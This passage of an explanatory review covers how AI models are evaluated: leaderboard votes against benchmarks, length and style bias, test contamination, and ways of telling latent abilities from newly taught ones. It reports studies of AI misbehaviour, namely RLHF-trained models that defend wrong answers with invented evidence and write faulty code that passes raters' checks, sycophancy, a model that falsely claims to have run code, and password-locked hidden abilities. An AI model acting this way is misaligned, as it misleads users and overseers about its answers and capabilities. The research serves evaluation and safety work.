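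LMArena's estimate covers luck, but developers usually enter versions that really differ. In the Cohere experiment, two candidates for one 32-billion-parameter model scored 1,097 and 1,059, though their margins of error overlapped slightly. LMArena considers it a benefit that votes help developers find their best model. That is true as long as the version voters like most is also the best one to use, but the Llama 4 release cast doubt on that assumption. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the public version to the site.

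The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allow several private versions. The site marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. New votes will correct a lucky score, but not one that is high because the developer tuned the model to please voters, since the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

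In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that testers preferred it to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2% of queries in three comparisons. The announcement also gives benchmark scores for both models and for o3-mini, a smaller model with extra training in reasoning.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
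| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row of the table, and testers preferred it too, so the table doesn't support the common view that users liked GPT-4.5 despite weak benchmark scores. But the two kinds of evidence show different amounts of improvement. GPT-4.5 solved four times as many competition problems as GPT-4o, while testers chose it only slightly more than half the time. That would make sense if few of their queries needed competition mathematics.

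GPT-4.5's unfavourable benchmark comparison is with o3-mini, and the announcement contains no human votes between the two models. The comparison shows that additional pre-training improves different skills from reasoning training. Reasoning training helped far more than extra size on mathematics, but GPT-4.5 scored three times as high as o3-mini on the paid programming jobs.

GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, is a clearer example of this disagreement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports a score of 94.6% on the 2025 AIME. With web search on, the model's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o and several other models. Many users protested and asked for GPT-4o back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

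One likely reason is that OpenAI had deliberately made the new model less flattering. In tests designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that such changes can reduce user satisfaction. Users who had valued GPT-4o's warmth lost a quality that mathematics scores don't measure.

Another reason for the disagreement is that many people who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o were not using the system that produced the published scores. OpenAI ran its evaluations at high reasoning effort, which it describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. In ChatGPT, a router chose between a fast model, which answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model.

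Protests also don't show what most people prefer, because satisfied users have no reason to complain. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) ranks models by users' side-by-side choices and corrects for length, formatting and loading time. On September 20, 2025, six weeks after the protests, the chat version of GPT-5 ranked first. But choosing between two replies is a poor test of what it is like to talk to the same model every day for a year, which many of the protesters said they missed.

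### Style mistaken for substance

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested how much a good style can help a weak model. They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers written by ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily.

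Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data didn't, and accuracy on factual questions even fell as data was added. In this experiment, fine-tuning quickly gave the imitators ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but added very little knowledge, and the crowd workers mostly couldn't tell that the knowledge was missing.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge answers with deliberately introduced flaws. They found a bias in favour of answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from the other qualities significantly improved the language models' judgements, but not the crowd workers'. Separate scoring doesn't help people judge accuracy if they don't know the right answer.

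Many benchmarks now use a language model as the judge, which is cheaper than human raters but doesn't solve the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that such judges' preferences didn't correlate with direct measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following. Their scores are closer to preference ratings than to test results, even when they appear in a table of benchmarks.

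### Length

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge documents written for 30 realistic legal tasks. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write three versions of each document, instructing it to make them excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth and precision. For some tasks the lawyers chose between pairs of documents, and for others they scored each document against an expert checklist.

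| Method | Favoured the better document | Median time per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two | 66.9% | 1.9 minutes |
| Scoring by checklist | 54.2% | 4.7 minutes |

Simple preference at first seems to work much better than the checklists. The checklists did badly partly because they missed differences between the two documents, giving both the same mark in about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion.

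But the better documents were also longer, so always picking the longer one would have been right 99.3% of the time. The team therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed the lengths. They kept the excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by the same margin. For example, if the excellent memo had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target for the rewrite was 1,300 words.

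Over 300 such pairs, the share of lawyers' choices that favoured the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage with a simple model. Let Q be the contribution of everything except length, and L the contribution of being longer:

- before the reversal: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after the reversal: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length. This estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the share not associated with length runs from 6% to 57%.

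This doesn't prove that the lawyers were fooled. A memo with 600 more words may cover an exception that the shorter version left out, which would be a sensible reason to prefer it. The rewritten documents could also have improved in ways other than length. But in the original comparisons, the lawyers favoured the longer document about as often when it was slightly longer as when it was far longer, which suggests that they were using length as a rule of thumb. If they had been counting useful points, a bigger difference in length should have made the choice easier.

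### Errors that raters miss

Even careful readers miss some mistakes because they don't have enough time to check. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied such mistakes in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to fine-tune chat models. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Some answers were about a long passage, and others were computer programs.

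After RLHF, the models were no more accurate, but they convinced more participants that their answers were right. The rate at which participants accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task. The models had become better at defending wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and at writing faulty programs that passed participants' simple checks.

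A developer who trains a model on people's approval and then measures success by approval will see steady progress, whether or not the answers are improving. A benchmark with known answers is a much better guide here. Giving raters more time should also help, but few preference votes come from people who spent even three minutes checking.

### Easy prompts and familiar names

Any good model can handle most of the prompts people type into a voting site. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), about a third of prompts count as hard and 5.5% as expert level, and the expert prompts separate the models more sharply.

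Easy prompts can hide a large difference between models. Suppose two models are equally good at everyday requests, so each wins half the votes, but one wins 80% of the votes on expert prompts, a lead of 241 rating points. If expert prompts make up 5.5% of the total, that model's overall win rate is 51.7% and its lead is about 11 points, which could easily be noise. A benchmark made only of difficult questions would show a wide gap between the same two models. Both results are accurate, but the vote is the better guide for someone who wants help with emails.

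Expectations can also affect a verdict. People who know they are using the newest or largest model may look for brilliance or for signs that the company has made it worse. Voting sites hide the models' names for this reason. LMArena also discards votes from conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which are less than 4% of all votes. Outside such sites, nearly everyone knows which model they are using, including everyone who asked for GPT-4o back. A researcher could measure the effect by showing people the same answer under two model names.

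### Faults in the benchmarks

Saturation is the simplest way benchmarks go wrong. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 AIME, which has 30 questions, so a later model could improve by fewer than two questions. Once several models are that close to the top, their order depends mostly on luck and mistakes in the answer key, while users may still notice real differences.

Leaked test questions raise a model's score without making the model better. The questions circulate on the internet, where developers collect training text. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 200-question test, and it memorized the answers to 20 of the questions from its training text. It will score about 64%, and nobody can tell from the score alone that the extra four points come from memorized answers. Researchers can check for this by rewriting the questions with new names and numbers. A model that can solve the problems should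 do about as well on the new version, while one that memorized the answers will do worse.

Developers can also train a model for a test without seeing its questions, by using similar material. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without data from Chatbot Arena, keeping the total amount of training the same. When arena data made up 70% of the examples, the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks benefited little. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data the site collected. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show that the same training would win human votes. That objection is fair, but the experiment is still evidence that training on similar prompts can double a benchmark score.

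Occasionally the measure is flawed. Some researchers score generated text by how well another language model can predict it, assuming that fluent text is predictable. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, wrote a program that prints the 400 most common tokens of its source text in order, over and over. It scored 19.6, better than the 20.7 of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (lower scores are better). The program's output begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of", and any reader would reject it.

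### Right once or right every time

Most benchmarks record whether a model gets each question right on one try, or on average. Users may ask the same sort of question every day, so they also care whether the model ever fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 136 groups of questions, each with an original and three close variants. The team ran 18 models six times on every question and calculated the chance of several kinds of success.

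| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in 4 tries | Right 4 times out of 4 | Right 4 times on all 4 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
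| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on one try. When they had to get all 16 tries right, across four runs of four variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Small differences between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be right.

Some of that widening comes from compounding. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of success on each try, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It did much better because its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they always failed, and half from questions they sometimes got right.

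The last two models in the table are among the smallest their developers offer. GPT-6 Luna trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 12.5 points at getting a question right at least once in four tries, and by 36.6 points at getting it right all four times. Much of the more expensive model's advantage is therefore consistency. This fits the earlier evidence on persuasion, where the main advantage of larger models was that they produced fewer unusable messages. But the developers don't publish the models' sizes, and the models surely differ in training too. Scores also don't always follow the developers' product tiers. Google's mid-priced Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% in the last column, above the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, although the margins of error overlap.

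These figures understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had failed. Errors in perceiving pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only questions, the nine best models answered correctly on all 16 tries 83% to 97% of the time. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, less than the best models, and nobody tested whether they could do so on all 16 tries.

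People and models get different questions wrong, which may explain some of the disagreement between users and benchmarks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, but found counting objects easier than the models did. A user who sees a model miscount objects may reasonably infer that it can't be trusted with anything harder, since that would be true of a person, but the inference is a poor one for a model.

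### Deciding which measure to believe

If a model ranks high with voters but low on a benchmark, or the reverse, these checks will usually show which result to rely on. They are best done in this order.

1. Make sure both results are for the same model at the same settings. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena was not the one it released, and GPT-5's benchmark scores came from a higher reasoning effort than most users got.
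2. Compare the difference with the margin of error. A ten-point lead in Chatbot Arena means a win rate of 51.4%, and one or two questions can reverse the order on a short exam. Often there is no disagreement left to explain.
3. Ask whether the voters could have caught the mistakes that matter. For facts, calculations, programs and summaries of long documents, trust a benchmark with known answers, or experts with time to check. For tone, clarity and pleasant conversation, trust the votes. Fiction is harder, because expert and lay readers may prefer different things.
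4. Look for a version of the ranking that corrects for length and formatting. If the model drops sharply, its popularity depends partly on presentation, and a request for brief answers may remove much of its advantage.
5. Find out what the benchmark contains and who has seen it. Give more weight to recent or private questions that resemble the intended work, and very little to an old public test on which every model scores above 90%.
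6. Consider what a rare failure would cost. If nobody will check the output, look for results from repeated runs, since neither a vote nor an average score shows how often a model fails. If a person will edit every draft, a better model may not improve the finished work, as Merali's trial of business tasks found.
7. If the results still conflict, run a blind test. Take about 200 prompts from the actual work, hide the models' names, shuffle the order of the answers and have someone competent choose. That is enough to detect a 60-to-40 preference about four times out of five. Ask for answers of similar length, and check the facts in a sample of the winners.

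## How a hidden capability can be told from a newly taught one

Votes and benchmarks both measure what a model writes in response to a particular prompt, so neither shows whether a model that improves with fine-tuning had the ability beforehand. Researchers have tried to find out by measuring how much information the training added, training as few parameters as possible, and sampling the model many times before fine-tuning to see what it could already produce. These methods sometimes give conflicting answers about the same model.

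### Why prompting understates ability

nost points out that a base model, unlike a mouse searching a maze for food, isn't rewarded for showing what it can do. It was trained to predict how a text continues, and the people who wrote its training texts knew very different amounts. If a page seems to be written by someone who is bad at chemistry, the most likely continuation contains chemistry mistakes, and a model that corrected them would have a higher loss.

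A model can also fail because it doesn't recognise the task. When janus asked GPT-3 to translate French without worked examples, GPT-3 often returned a blank line or more French instead of a translation. Translation scores are averages over many sentences, so these failures look like poor translation. If a model earns 30 points for each sentence it translates but attempts only half of them, it averages 15, the same as a model that earns 15 on every sentence. janus concluded that worked examples helped mainly by making it clear that the task was translation. A single example sometimes made the results worse, because GPT-3 treated the example's content as relevant to the next sentence.

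In a comment on nost's essay, janus gives a cleaner case, in which GPT-3 had to sort lists of five whole numbers.

| Prompt | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Description in plain English, no examples | 28% |
| Ten solved examples | 50% |
| Written like Python documentation and code, no examples | 76% |

The best prompt contained no solved examples or extra information about how to sort, and GPT-3's parameters were the same in all three tests. GPT-3 could therefore already sort about three-quarters of such lists, and anyone who tried only the plain English prompt would have underestimated this ability by nearly two-thirds.

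If a model succeeds at a task when prompted, it has the ability, provided the prompt doesn't give the answer away. Failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because a different prompt might work. But people who keep refining a prompt add their own knowledge of the language and the task, and nost argues that the final score then measures the person and the model together.

Prompting can also distort the measured effect of model size. Larger models are better both at working out what task the tester intends and at doing it, and a score combines the two. Some of the apparent gain in ability at the task may therefore come from understanding the prompt better.

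### A small model that matched GPT-3

nost also relied on a comparison in the GPT-3 paper. BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller, scored about as well after fine-tuning as GPT-3 did on most tasks with 10 to 100 examples in its prompt. nost saw two possibilities: GPT-3 could do far more than its prompted scores showed, or all that extra size had added hardly any intelligence. In a later note, nost cited a method called P-tuning, which finds a prompt by training instead of by hand. It made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, so ordinary prompts had indeed been holding the GPT models back.

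The comparison with BERT-Large is weaker evidence of hidden ability than the sorting test. BERT-Large usually had many more than 100 training examples, though only a few hundred on some tasks, and it may have learned the tasks from them. If so, its scores show how much a small model can learn, not what either model could do beforehand.

nost anticipated this objection. A purist would freeze the language model and train only a small extra component that reads its internal activity, so that the model itself could learn nothing new. nost doubted that this precaution mattered, because researchers had obtained the benefits of full fine-tuning by training only the biases. A bias is a number that makes one unit of the network respond more or less readily, so adjusting it mostly strengthens or weakens patterns that the model can already recognise. That makes hidden ability plausible, but a large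 model can have hundreds of thousands of biases, which leaves plenty of room to store something new.

### Counting the bits that training adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model takes in from its training examples. The idea is that a model with a hidden ability needs only a little information to start using it, while a model without the ability needs a lot. The calculation has four steps:

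1. Before the model trains on an example, record its loss on the correct answer.
2. Train on that example, move to the next and repeat, adding up the losses.
3. Finish the training, which may include more passes through the same examples, and measure the average loss on new test examples.
4. Multiply the test loss by the number of training examples, and subtract the result from the sum.

In symbols, with n training examples:

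EDL = (loss 1 + loss 2 + … + loss n) − n × final test loss

EDL stands for excess description length. The sum is the number of bits needed to send someone the answers if the sender and receiver have identical copies of the model and train them in step. Training can't remove some of those bits, because the answers are partly unpredictable. Subtracting them leaves the information that the model absorbed and can use on new questions. Memorising the training answers doesn't count, because it doesn't lower the test loss.

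Suppose the loss of each of two models falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.2 bits per answer. One model takes 20 examples to get there and the other takes 1,000.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20 | 1,000 |
| Average loss during training | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Sum of losses | 22 | 1,100 |
| Examples × final test loss | 4 | 200 |
| EDL in bits | 18 | 900 |

A comparison of scores before and after training would not distinguish the two models, even though one absorbed 50 times as much information as the other. The model that absorbed less learned faster, probably because it already knew most of what it needed and the other didn't.

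EDL has to be judged against the size of the improvement, because a model that already answers well has little left to gain and so absorbs little from more examples.

### What the toy models predict

Donoway and colleagues use simple imaginary learners to work out how EDL should behave. If coin tosses decide the correct answers, each answer takes 1 bit to encode, however long training lasts. Twenty examples therefore take 20 bits. The final test loss is still 1 bit per example, or 20 bits for twenty examples, so EDL is 20 − 20 = 0. The model may memorise the tosses, but it learns nothing that helps it predict new ones. Researchers can shuffle the answers in a real training set and check that EDL falls to about zero.

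A single example can greatly improve a model's performance if the model already has the necessary capability. Suppose a model gives equal probability to eight kinds of reply to "What is 2 + 2?", including "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem". An example with the reply "4" provides 3 bits of information, because the model had given it a probability of one in eight. If that example shows which kind of reply the task requires, the model's loss falls by 3 bits on every later question. A tiny amount of information produces this large improvement because the model could already do the arithmetic.

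The paper overstates this point when it says that a label's average information about the underlying rule can be large even if the label itself has little uncertainty. A yes-or-no answer can give at most 1 bit on average. If one answer has a one-in-eight chance, it gives 3 bits when it occurs, but the other gives only about 0.2 bits, so the average is about half a bit.

Teaching looks different if a task requires many separate pieces of knowledge. Imagine 100 concepts, each of which saves 1 bit per question once the model has seen an example of it. Training examples and test questions both draw on the concepts at random. The paper's formula gives these figures:

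| Training examples | Concepts seen | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 63 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 83 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 99 | 96 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 |

To tell a hidden ability from a newly taught one, researchers repeat the fine-tuning with training sets of different sizes and compare the EDL per example. For a hidden ability, this should fall from the start. The proposed sign of teaching is a rise followed by a fall. With 20 examples, the training helps little because most test questions concern concepts that the model has never seen. As the training set covers more of these concepts, each example helps more, until most examples repeat what the model already knows.

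This test can mislead when the answers share a format. If every answer begins "The answer is", a model learns those words from a few examples and its loss drops quickly. EDL per example then falls, as it would if training were drawing out a hidden ability, and rises only later, when the model starts learning the content. Researchers who stopped early would mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer, or teaching the format first.

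EDL can also miss a rare skill. A new rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of questions improves the average by just 0.01 bits per question. That is a serious weakness if those questions matter most.

The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew what the model had learned. They first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then fine-tuned them on a task that needed it. According to Donoway and colleagues, teaching the skill first changed the pattern from that of a newly taught ability to that of a hidden one, and reduced the information required by a factor of 10 to 100. They also report finding both patterns in Llama and Qwen models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

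### The same model can absorb 18 bits or 180

EDL depends on how the model is trained as well as on what it could already do. In the invented case, the fast learner absorbed 18 bits from 20 examples. Suppose a researcher cuts the learning rate to a tenth, and the same model then needs 200 examples to reach the same loss. The losses now add up to 220 bits, and subtracting 40 gives an EDL of 180 bits, even though the model started with the same capability as in the first run.

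Batching has a similar effect. If the model processes all 20 examples in one batch before its first update, each has the initial loss of 2.0 bits, for a total of 40 bits. If repeated passes then bring the test loss down to 0.2 bits per example, or 4 bits for all 20, EDL is 40 − 4 = 36 bits, twice the original figure.

Donoway and colleagues call EDL's dependence on the training method "not a defect but a feature", since some methods do extract information more efficiently. That is reasonable for comparing training methods, but it makes EDL harder to use for finding out which capabilities a model already had, because no fixed number of bits can mark the boundary between hidden and new. They advise using the same method whenever EDL is compared across models. Even then, a learning rate that suits one model may be too low for another and make it appear to lack a capability it has. A fairer comparison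 would tune the training for each model and measure how few bits it needs to reach a given test loss.

The theory also covers only training on example answers. Many recent models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and the theory would need more work before anyone could use it to estimate how much a model absorbs from that kind of training.

### Training a hundred parameters

Researchers can limit where a model stores new information instead of counting the bits. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway, Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models by changing only a few randomly chosen parameters. They compared each result with the same model before fine-tuning and after full fine-tuning.

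| Parameters trained | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | up to 50% |
| Thousands to tens of thousands | 95% |

If a model scores 40% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, recovering half of the gap means scoring 60%. Half was the best recovery with so few trained parameters, not the usual one. Recovery followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew, and this pattern held across model families, sizes and types of task.

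A hundred 32-bit parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. The rules of arithmetic and the meanings of thousands of words could not fit in that space, so a model that needs them must have had them already. The random choice of parameters strengthens the argument, because if the researchers had searched a model of 7 billion parameters for the best hundred, the choice itself could have carried about 2,700 more bits.

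The argument gets weaker as fine-tuning changes more parameters. Ten thousand parameters can hold 40,000 characters, enough for a short manual. They may store much less in practice, but the size of the update no longer rules out new content. Closing the first half of the gap is therefore better evidence of hidden ability than closing the rest.

### Do few parameters prove that the ability was there?

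In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, each of which adjusts many of the model's parameters together in directions fixed beforehand. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised the score of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

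The starting score of 76% may exaggerate the gain, because another table in the same paper lists a score of 88.2% for the untrained model on the same test, taken from an earlier project. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a change in the form of the answers. But training the 13 numbers also raised the average score on six sets of harder mathematics problems from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after full fine-tuning. Those numbers take up only 26 bytes, which can't hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in their original training, which would help explain why they needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models did.

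When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 parameters on worked solutions instead of rewards, the model reached only 83%, and training 120 parameters raised that to just 84%. They think this is because a model that imitates a solution has to learn its wording and layout as well as its mathematics, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. If they're right, the number of parameters needed depends partly on the training signal, and failure with a tiny update doesn't prove that an ability was missing.

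A tiny update can also teach something new if the new thing is small. Suppose a company appointed a director yesterday, and a model trains on a few sentences containing the director's name. The name might take 20 bits to encode, which would easily fit in a few parameters. The model can't have known the name beforehand, but the bit count and parameter count would be similar to those for a hidden ability.

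The number of parameters needed also isn't proportional to the number of bits absorbed. Donoway and colleagues report that restricted training starts to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 absorbed bits per parameter for hidden abilities, and above 1 bit per parameter for new ones. At those rates, the fast learner, which absorbs 18 bits, would need 180 to 1,800 parameters, and the slow learner, which absorbs 900 bits, would need at most about 900. So the model with the hidden ability could need more parameters than the one learning from scratch.

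Comparing a behaviour with a control avoids the need for a fixed threshold. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested whether models learn a behaviour more easily if they already tend towards it. They trained random fractions of an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model. One test used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. An earlier automated search had found prompts that trigger this claim, but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs.

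When the team trained 5% of the adapter on examples of false claims about running code, the model reached 64% of the score it got from training the whole adapter. The figure was zero for anger and for drugs. Only fractions between the two extremes were informative, because the model learned nothing when the team trained much smaller fractions and learned all three behaviours when they trained the whole adapter.

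This method detects tendencies, not abilities. In another test, a Gemma model learned to express distress with 5% of the adapter's parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek. Gemma can already write Greek, but it doesn't normally do so when someone writes to it in English. A model may therefore need many parameters to overcome a strong habit, even when it already has the ability. Kane and colleagues also say they haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

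### Capability as what a model can reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as making behaviour that was already within the model's reach before training more common, and creation as bringing new behaviour within reach. They count behaviour as within reach only if the model can produce it on a finite budget, which includes sampling, search and limited training. The limit is needed because a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability, so almost any model could in principle write a correct proof by luck.

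They call this a free-energy perspective because the mathematics resembles that of physical systems settling into low-energy states. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, and training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the odds of a right answer against a wrong one change like this:

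new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.1, the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

| Chance of a right answer before | Chance after |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 45 million |

The improvement in the first row would look like a major new skill on a benchmark, but the model could already produce the right answer about once in every hundred tries. In the last row, the same reward has almost no effect. Real training would do even worse there, because the model would almost never produce a right answer to reward.

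Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

| The behaviour before training | What it takes to bring it out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Examples or rewards that make it reliable | Elicitation |
| Rare, but present in a large set of samples | A way to pick out the successes | Elicitation |
| At the end of a long chain of unlikely steps | Search, tools or rewards for partial progress | Creation |
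| Out of reach altogether | New information or a different model | Creation |

Both imitation and reinforcement learning can bring out old abilities or create new ones, although imitation is commonly thought to do only the first and reinforcement learning only the second. A model that imitates its own best answers learns nothing it couldn't already reach, but one that imitates solutions from a stronger model or a long search may learn a great deal. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model mostly makes existing answers more common, but combined with search or tools it can lead to answers the model would never have found by sampling. When a study finds that reinforcement learning beats imitation, the result may depend on what the imitating model was given to imitate. A fair comparison would give it successful samples as well.

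That argument is sound, but the boundary it relies on depends on how many samples are taken. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, someone who takes 100 samples has about a 10% chance of seeing a success, while someone who takes 10,000 is almost certain to see one. After the same training, the first person would probably report a new ability and the second a hidden one. Li and Liu accept this, and describe reachability as a diagnostic idea without a single correct way to measure it. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how often real training falls into each of the four situations.

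### Where the definitions disagree

Counting the bits a model absorbed during fine-tuning and looking for an ability in repeated samples can lead to different conclusions about whether the ability was hidden or newly taught. The following cases are simplified, and the last column assumes the researcher has a budget for sampling but not for training.

| Case | Verdict from bits absorbed | Verdict from sampling |
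|---|---|---|
| A model can translate, but often just repeats the French | Hidden | Hidden |
| A password unlocks an ability, and so do a few training examples | Hidden | New |
| A model learns the name of a director appointed yesterday | Hidden | New |
| A model learns the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions | New | Hidden |

The last row is a problem for sampling. A model with no information about the questions will still output "yes" about half the time and "no" the other half, so a few samples of each question nearly always include the right answer, even though the model hadn't learned the 1,000 facts. Learning them takes about 1,000 bits, which EDL would correctly count as teaching. A defender of the reachability definition could reply that the ability is getting all 1,000 right together, which guessing would not achieve. But then the answer depends on how the researcher describes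 the ability, and researchers usually sample each question separately.

Repeated sampling can also miss a capability that a model already has. Researchers have deliberately trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, for example in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), so they know the ability is there. Someone without the password could take a million samples, never see the ability and wrongly conclude that later training had created it.

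If the budget allows a small amount of training, as Li and Liu's does, the password case is classified correctly. But a model can also learn the new director's name within that budget, since a few examples are enough. Telling the two cases apart requires test questions that go beyond the training examples, because neither the number of bits nor the size of the budget distinguishes them. After training on ten chemistry answers, a model with locked chemistry knowledge can answer questions about compounds that the examples never mentioned. Learning the director's name doesn't help a model answer other questions about the company.

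## Laboratory tests where the hidden capability is known

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model could do before fine-tuning, so researchers can't check whether a method has estimated that capability correctly. In a laboratory test, they give a model an ability and then train it to stop showing that ability. They then fine-tune the model again and count the examples or training steps it needs to recover the ability. The best tests also give the same final training to a control model that never had the ability. If the first model recovers the ability much faster than the control learns it, some of the ability had survived the earlier training.

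### A thin layer over an intact ability

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) used models small enough for researchers to examine their internal workings. In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often a chosen letter appeared in a string. The team then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

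Models took this shortcut when b had made up only 0.1% of their original training on counting. After fine-tuning on such strings, they did well on new strings only when the shortcut still worked. Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper", a small change on top of an ability that stays as it was. When b had made up 10% or 30% of the original counting training, models learned to count b properly, as long as the shortcut failed on some of the fine-tuning strings.

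After fine-tuning, a model could appear to have lost the ability to count a. The team found in several ways that it often hadn't:

- Deleting 5 to 15 of the network's units restored the counting of a and made the counting of b worse.
- A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity could usually still recover the number of a's.
- The team had written the counting procedure directly into a second set of models. After fine-tuning to count b, most of these still drew their information from the a's.
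- With further training on the original task, models with enough practice on b could count a again within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little practice took about 3,000. A control that had learned only to count b needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a, and a higher learning rate.

The models with little practice needed only a third fewer training steps than the control, so the evidence is weaker for them. At a higher learning rate, and without a reliable shortcut, fine-tuning changed what the network computed, and even models with little practice on b learned to count it. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a new procedure, but these models usually adapted an old one when that was enough.

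The team repeated the test with language models that write simple stories. The models had learned to include plot twists, and the team fine-tuned them to stop. The table shows how often twists appeared as the team retrained the models to write them, for the most effective of three suppression methods, at two learning rates.

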